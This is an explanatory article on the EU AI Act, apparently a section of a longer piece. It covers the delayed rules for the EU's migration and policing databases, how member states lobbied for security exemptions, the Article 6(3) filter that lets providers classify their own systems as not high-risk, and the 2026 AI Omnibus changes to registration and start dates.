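The EU runs several large databases for policing and migration. The Schengen Information System holds alerts on wanted and missing people, Eurodac stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers, and other systems record visas, border crossings and the criminal convictions of non-EU citizens. Under Article 111, AI components that enter service in these databases before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the Act until 31 December 2030.

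The most invasive cases, according to Statewatch, are the visa database and ETIAS, the travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Both are to use algorithms to judge whether an applicant might pose a security, health or illegal immigration risk. This profiling will affect millions of people who travel legally.

The bans in Article 5 already apply to the databases, although Statewatch calls the delay a "total exemption". Verfassungsblog adds that human rights law still binds governments and EU agencies in the meantime. Other public authorities also get extra time, until 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems they already have when the duties begin. That is only five months less than the databases get, but those authorities lose the extra time if they significantly change the system's design. Article 111 sets no such condition for the databases, so their operators could rebuild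 a profiling tool in 2028 and keep the extra time.

Parliament had also accepted a delay. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, Access Now asked the negotiators to considerably shorten the grace period for migration databases.

### How governments argued for the exemptions

Maggiore and her colleagues at the journalists' network Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later supported the French position. A source in Parliament called this battle one of the toughest and said, "we lost it".

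Police also lobbied on the Council's position through the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior officers. According to a Europol document that Statewatch obtained, this led to "important changes", including on fingerprinting and on the duty to publish which AI systems police use. Both changes match gaps in the final law, though a lobby group may exaggerate its influence.

The governments argued partly that the treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU should stay out of it. They also cited public security. In November 2023 France wanted police to remain able to search for someone by a visible sign of religion or political opinion, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Greece asked for the ban on live biometric surveillance to explicitly exclude prisons and border zones. Denmark said any ban on emotion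 recognition must be proportionate and apply only where there is a risk of discrimination.

Some secrecy is justified, because smugglers who know which sensors cover a stretch of coast will land somewhere else. That is a good reason to hide technical details and locations, but a weaker reason to hide the fact that a border authority scores travellers at all. Annex VIII already exempts police and migration systems from the duty to file instructions for use. Lawmakers could have withheld other sensitive items the same way and published the rest.

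### A separate regime for migrants?

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition argued in its March 2024 statement that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. It said migrants would suffer first because these authorities already watch them most closely. The coalition had wanted lawmakers to ban both discriminatory risk assessments of migrants and forecasts that help authorities push people back at a border.

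Parliament never proposed either ban, even though Caterina Rodelli of Access Now had called the June 2023 vote, before it took place, Parliament's "last chance" to outlaw dangerous AI in migration. So the member states aren't solely to blame for this gap. Access Now wrote in December that protections for migrants had been missing "from the very outset", but it overlooked Parliament's vote to ban emotion recognition at borders.

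The unequal treatment is clearest in the rules on prediction, which ban predicting crime solely from a person's profile but include no equivalent ban for visa applicants. The Commission's examples of permitted high-risk systems include one that uses nationality and similar characteristics to rank applicants by how likely they are to overstay. Another infers from a named traveller's recent online searches whether that person intends to migrate irregularly. Such systems are legal unless they amount to social scoring or a banned form of crime prediction.

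People outside the EU also have fewer rights. The Act covers affected persons only if they are in the Union, so someone who applies for a visa from abroad can't use it to demand an explanation of an AI-assisted refusal, though data protection law may offer a way to get one. The Commission counts a voice analysis tool in consular visa interviews as high-risk, so its provider must document it, manage its risks and allow for human oversight wherever the applicant lives. Statewatch therefore exaggerates when it says that such applicants enjoy none of the Act's protections.

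So the technical duties for migration systems are largely the same as for other high-risk systems, but outsiders have much less chance to find out whether anyone follows them. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and her colleagues that the exemptions would make little difference in practice, because a gap in the AI Act does not make a practice legal and national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less hopeful. She said that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain or don't trust that anyone will take them seriously. This is especially true of asylum seekers, who would have to challenge the same authorities that decide whether they may stay.

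## Can developers exempt themselves from the high-risk rules?

The Act's technical duties protect a job applicant, a borrower or an asylum seeker only if the AI system involved counts as high-risk. A provider can decide that its own system is an exception to the Annex III list, and no authority has to agree beforehand. That decision frees both the provider and the deployer from the high-risk duties. Access Now called this "filter" a structural loophole. It was right that providers make the decision, but the law gives them less room than Access Now suggested.

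### How the filter entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no filter, but providers still had to judge for themselves whether their product fell within Annex III. Under the Council's and Parliament's versions, they would also decide whether a product on that list was high-risk. A footnote in Access Now's September 2023 *Joint statement* compares the two versions. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to count a system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's test was vague, but providers relying on it had to notify a national authority, which then had three months to respond. The adopted law has more precise criteria but does not include this check.

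The negotiators merged the two versions in October 2023. In a note before the talks of 2 and 3 October, the Council of the EU assumed that Annex III systems are high-risk unless, exceptionally, they pose no significant risk. Parliament's Legal Service then criticised the exemptions. According to Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*, Parliament's negotiators kept the exemptions but circulated a revised text with safeguards. Systems that profile people would stay high-risk, authorities could review providers' classifications and fine those that misclassified their systems, and the Commission could adjust the criteria.

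The three institutions agreed on the wording of Article 6 at a session that ended on 25 October, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). The filter was therefore largely settled six weeks before the December deal. The law firm noted that nobody had yet explained how a provider would prove its system qualified.

### The test in Article 6

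The adopted text is on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
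- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, by flagging unusual grades from one teacher);
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The text doesn't make clear how the general risk test relates to the four conditions, and a system might meet a condition and still be dangerous, or meet none and be harmless. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider must demonstrate that its system meets at least one condition, and there is no separate assessment of risk. To compensate, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly and requires that exempt systems not materially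 influence the decision. Relying on the conditions gives providers more certainty than an open-ended risk test would, but the Commission accepts that some risks may remain in exempt systems.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the filter's conditions. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR and includes automated evaluations of someone's reliability, health or performance at work. According to the Commission's examples, a company may use the filter for software that checks anonymised records of past hiring decisions for bias, but not if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

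Under Article 6(4), a provider who uses the filter must write down its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. It must also register the system in the EU database and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Under the Commission's draft, the provider should describe the system's purpose, explain why that purpose falls under Annex III, say which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone.

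Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can later evaluate the system and, if it disagrees with the provider's assessment, require the provider to meet the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around those rules. Showing that a provider meant to evade the law will often be harder than showing that it was wrong, so a provider with a plausible written assessment may risk little more than an order to comply.

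The Commission can change the four conditions without a new law. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that Annex III covers some systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deleting it is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may reduce the overall level of protection.

### Two hiring tools

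Annex III covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software" as an example of a high-risk use. But sorting can mean very different things: one company might sell a tool that sorts job applications by file format and converts them to a single format, while another might sell a tool that ranks applicants by how well they suit the job.

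| Step | Format tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does Annex III cover the use? | Yes, it processes job applications | Yes, it evaluates candidates |
| Does it meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, it only prepares the files | No, it makes an assessment of its own |
| Does it materially influence the decision? | No | Yes, recruiters work from its ranking |
| Does it profile people? | No, it evaluates nobody | Yes, it evaluates their suitability |
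| Result | Not high-risk, but the provider must document its assessment and register the tool | High-risk, with all the duties |

Under the Commission's draft, the ranking tool stays high-risk even if recruiters can override every score, because requiring human involvement alone doesn't exempt a provider from the rules. The provider also can't split the tool into small modules and exempt each one, since the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

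Many real products fall between the two. The Commission would exempt a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, but not one that searches CVs and online profiles using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. Yet a database search also returns some candidates and leaves out others, so a provider that adds a slightly better search function could lose the exemption without noticing. Even the Commission has trouble keeping the categories apart, since it describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory work.

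Software that writes job descriptions can be exempt if a recruiter has already decided what qualifications and skills the job needs. It is high-risk if the software chooses them, because a requirement based on past hiring can exclude people before anyone has applied.

A provider can also conclude that its product falls outside Annex III. The Commission's examples include a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs and one that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements. The duties to document and register in Article 6(4) don't apply to such products, so an unscrupulous company may prefer to describe its product as something other than a recruitment tool rather than use the filter. Companies could have done this under the 2021 proposal too, and restoring the original Article 6 would not have prevented it.

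### What the critics predicted

More than 115 organisations signed the September 2023 statement, among them Access Now, EDRi, Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" and asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's original wording. The signatories predicted four harms:

- great legal uncertainty about which systems are high-risk;
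- different interpretations in different member states, which would fragment the EU's single market;
- national authorities without the resources to check developers' assessments;
- unscrupulous developers avoiding the basic safety requirements, at the expense of responsible ones.

When they wrote this, Parliament's vague test of "significant risk" was still under negotiation. The four conditions and the profiling rule have since reduced the uncertainty, and authorities can impose fines, which gives developers some reason to be honest. The prediction about resources has held up better. Authorities review a provider's decision only afterwards, if at all, and each review requires staff who understand both the law and the software. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 partly because member states had been slow to set up these authorities.

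The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, made a similar argument in a letter to the three institutions on 8 November 2023 (*UNITED NATIONS*, 2023). An annex warned that self-assessment would create "considerable legal uncertainty", undercut enforcement and accountability, and might eventually undermine the Act's core benefits. It also argued that classification should depend on foreseeable effects on human rights, not only on technical or safety concerns. Article 6(3) names fundamental rights, so the law meets that second request, at least on paper.

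The letter came two weeks after lawmakers had agreed on the wording, though they could still have reopened the wording in December. Access Now later accused them of disregarding the letter.

Access Now also cited a "damning" opinion from Parliament's Legal Service. In *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Schmalenberger (2023) asked Parliament for a copy under the EU's access-to-documents rules. Parliament replied that the Legal Service had not drawn up a formal legal opinion. It found one informal document from the service, a "non-paper" of 13 October 2023 on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, and published it. Digital Watch also describes the lawyers' view as critical of the exemptions. Access Now was therefore right that Parliament's own lawyers had objected, but a non-paper is a discussion document and carries less weight than a formal legal opinion.

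### The case that the rules are too strict

DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, wanted a wider exemption. In its *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (23 October 2023), it objected to the rule that profiling always makes a system high-risk. It called the rule "a significant loophole to the exemption" and said the rule might add an overly broad new area to Annex III. It wanted profiling to count only when the profiling had significant legal effects on the person concerned.

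The adopted rule applies only to systems that Annex III already covers, so it doesn't create a new high-risk area. An online shop that profiles customers to recommend shoes is not affected. DOT Europe had a better argument about flexibility, since software that looks for bias among recruiters may do more good than harm but becomes high-risk as soon as it evaluates them. But under DOT Europe's alternative, each provider would have judged how serious the effects of its own profiling were. That would have made the filter much closer to what Access Now feared, because many of the most consequential uses in Annex III, such as scoring borrowers or ranking job applicants, involve profiling.

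The technology lobby group CCIA later publicised a 2024 study by the law professor Martin Ebers, who found that the high-risk classification lacks adequate empirical support and warned of legal uncertainty, overregulation and unjustified costs. CCIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the criticism helps to explain why lawmakers wanted a filter. Annex III describes broad uses, and under the 2021 proposal a tool that converts files would have carried the same duties as one that ranks people. The organisations that wanted the original text back did not explain how the law should treat such harmless tools.

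A narrower list might have dealt with this problem without leaving the decision to providers. Lawmakers could also have kept the notification that Parliament proposed, which would have given an authority a chance to object before a product reached the market. But a narrow list can miss new kinds of product, and notification could have left authorities with thousands of harmless file converters to examine.

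### The 2026 draft guidelines

Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Like the guidelines on the bans, the final version will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to start from the Commission's reading.

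The draft favours the filter's critics in important respects. The Commission argues that an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights must be narrow, and it gives many examples of hiring software that can't qualify. However, CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the digital rights group CDT Europe warned that several of these examples could lead to inconsistent application of the law. The organisations predicted something close to this in 2023, although the Commission can still correct the examples before it adopts the final text.

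### What remains of registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would have ended the duty to register systems exempted through the filter. Providers would still have had to write an assessment, and authorities could still have asked for it. But EDRi, Access Now and their partners pointed out in their joint analysis of June 2026 that an authority might not have known which providers to ask. The public would have had almost no record of a provider's decision to exempt its system.

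Parliament and the Council rejected that part of the proposal. They wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the public entry by deleting two points from section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a provider must register when it uses the filter. The deleted points were a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk (point 7) and a list of the member states where it is available (point 9).

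The entry still gives the provider, the system, its purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A journalist could therefore learn that a company considers its recruitment software a "narrow procedural task", but not why, or whether employers in a given country can buy it. EDRi and its partners said this would make such systems hard to track across borders.

Lawmakers justified the change as a way to cut compliance costs. Dropping the summary of grounds can't save much, because the provider must already have explained its reasons in the written assessment and would only have had to condense them. The summary would have been useful because an outsider who read a weak explanation could have alerted an authority that otherwise had no reason to look at the product. The authority can still demand the full assessment, but it has to suspect a problem first.

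### The later start

The AI Omnibus also postponed the classification rules and most of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited missing technical standards and the slow progress of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

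IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's lateness with the guidelines contributed to the delay, and that businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. More than 110 EU-based companies took part in that campaign.

Because the rules were postponed, nobody knows yet how many providers will use the filter or how often they will misuse it. The database can give a first count once the rules apply, but it won't include products whose providers decided that Annex III did not cover them at all.

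The new date also creates a way around the rules that is separate from the filter. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. If a company lawfully sells even a single copy of its applicant-ranking tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems does not apply to those sales.

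EDRi and its partners warned that this gives providers a reason to rush products onto the market. A company that uses the filter must meet a condition, write down its reasons and register the system, while one that sells early enough can skip all three steps and may also profile applicants. Software that changes often may soon lose this advantage, because a significant redesign triggers the full duties, but the Act lets the provider judge first whether a redesign is significant.
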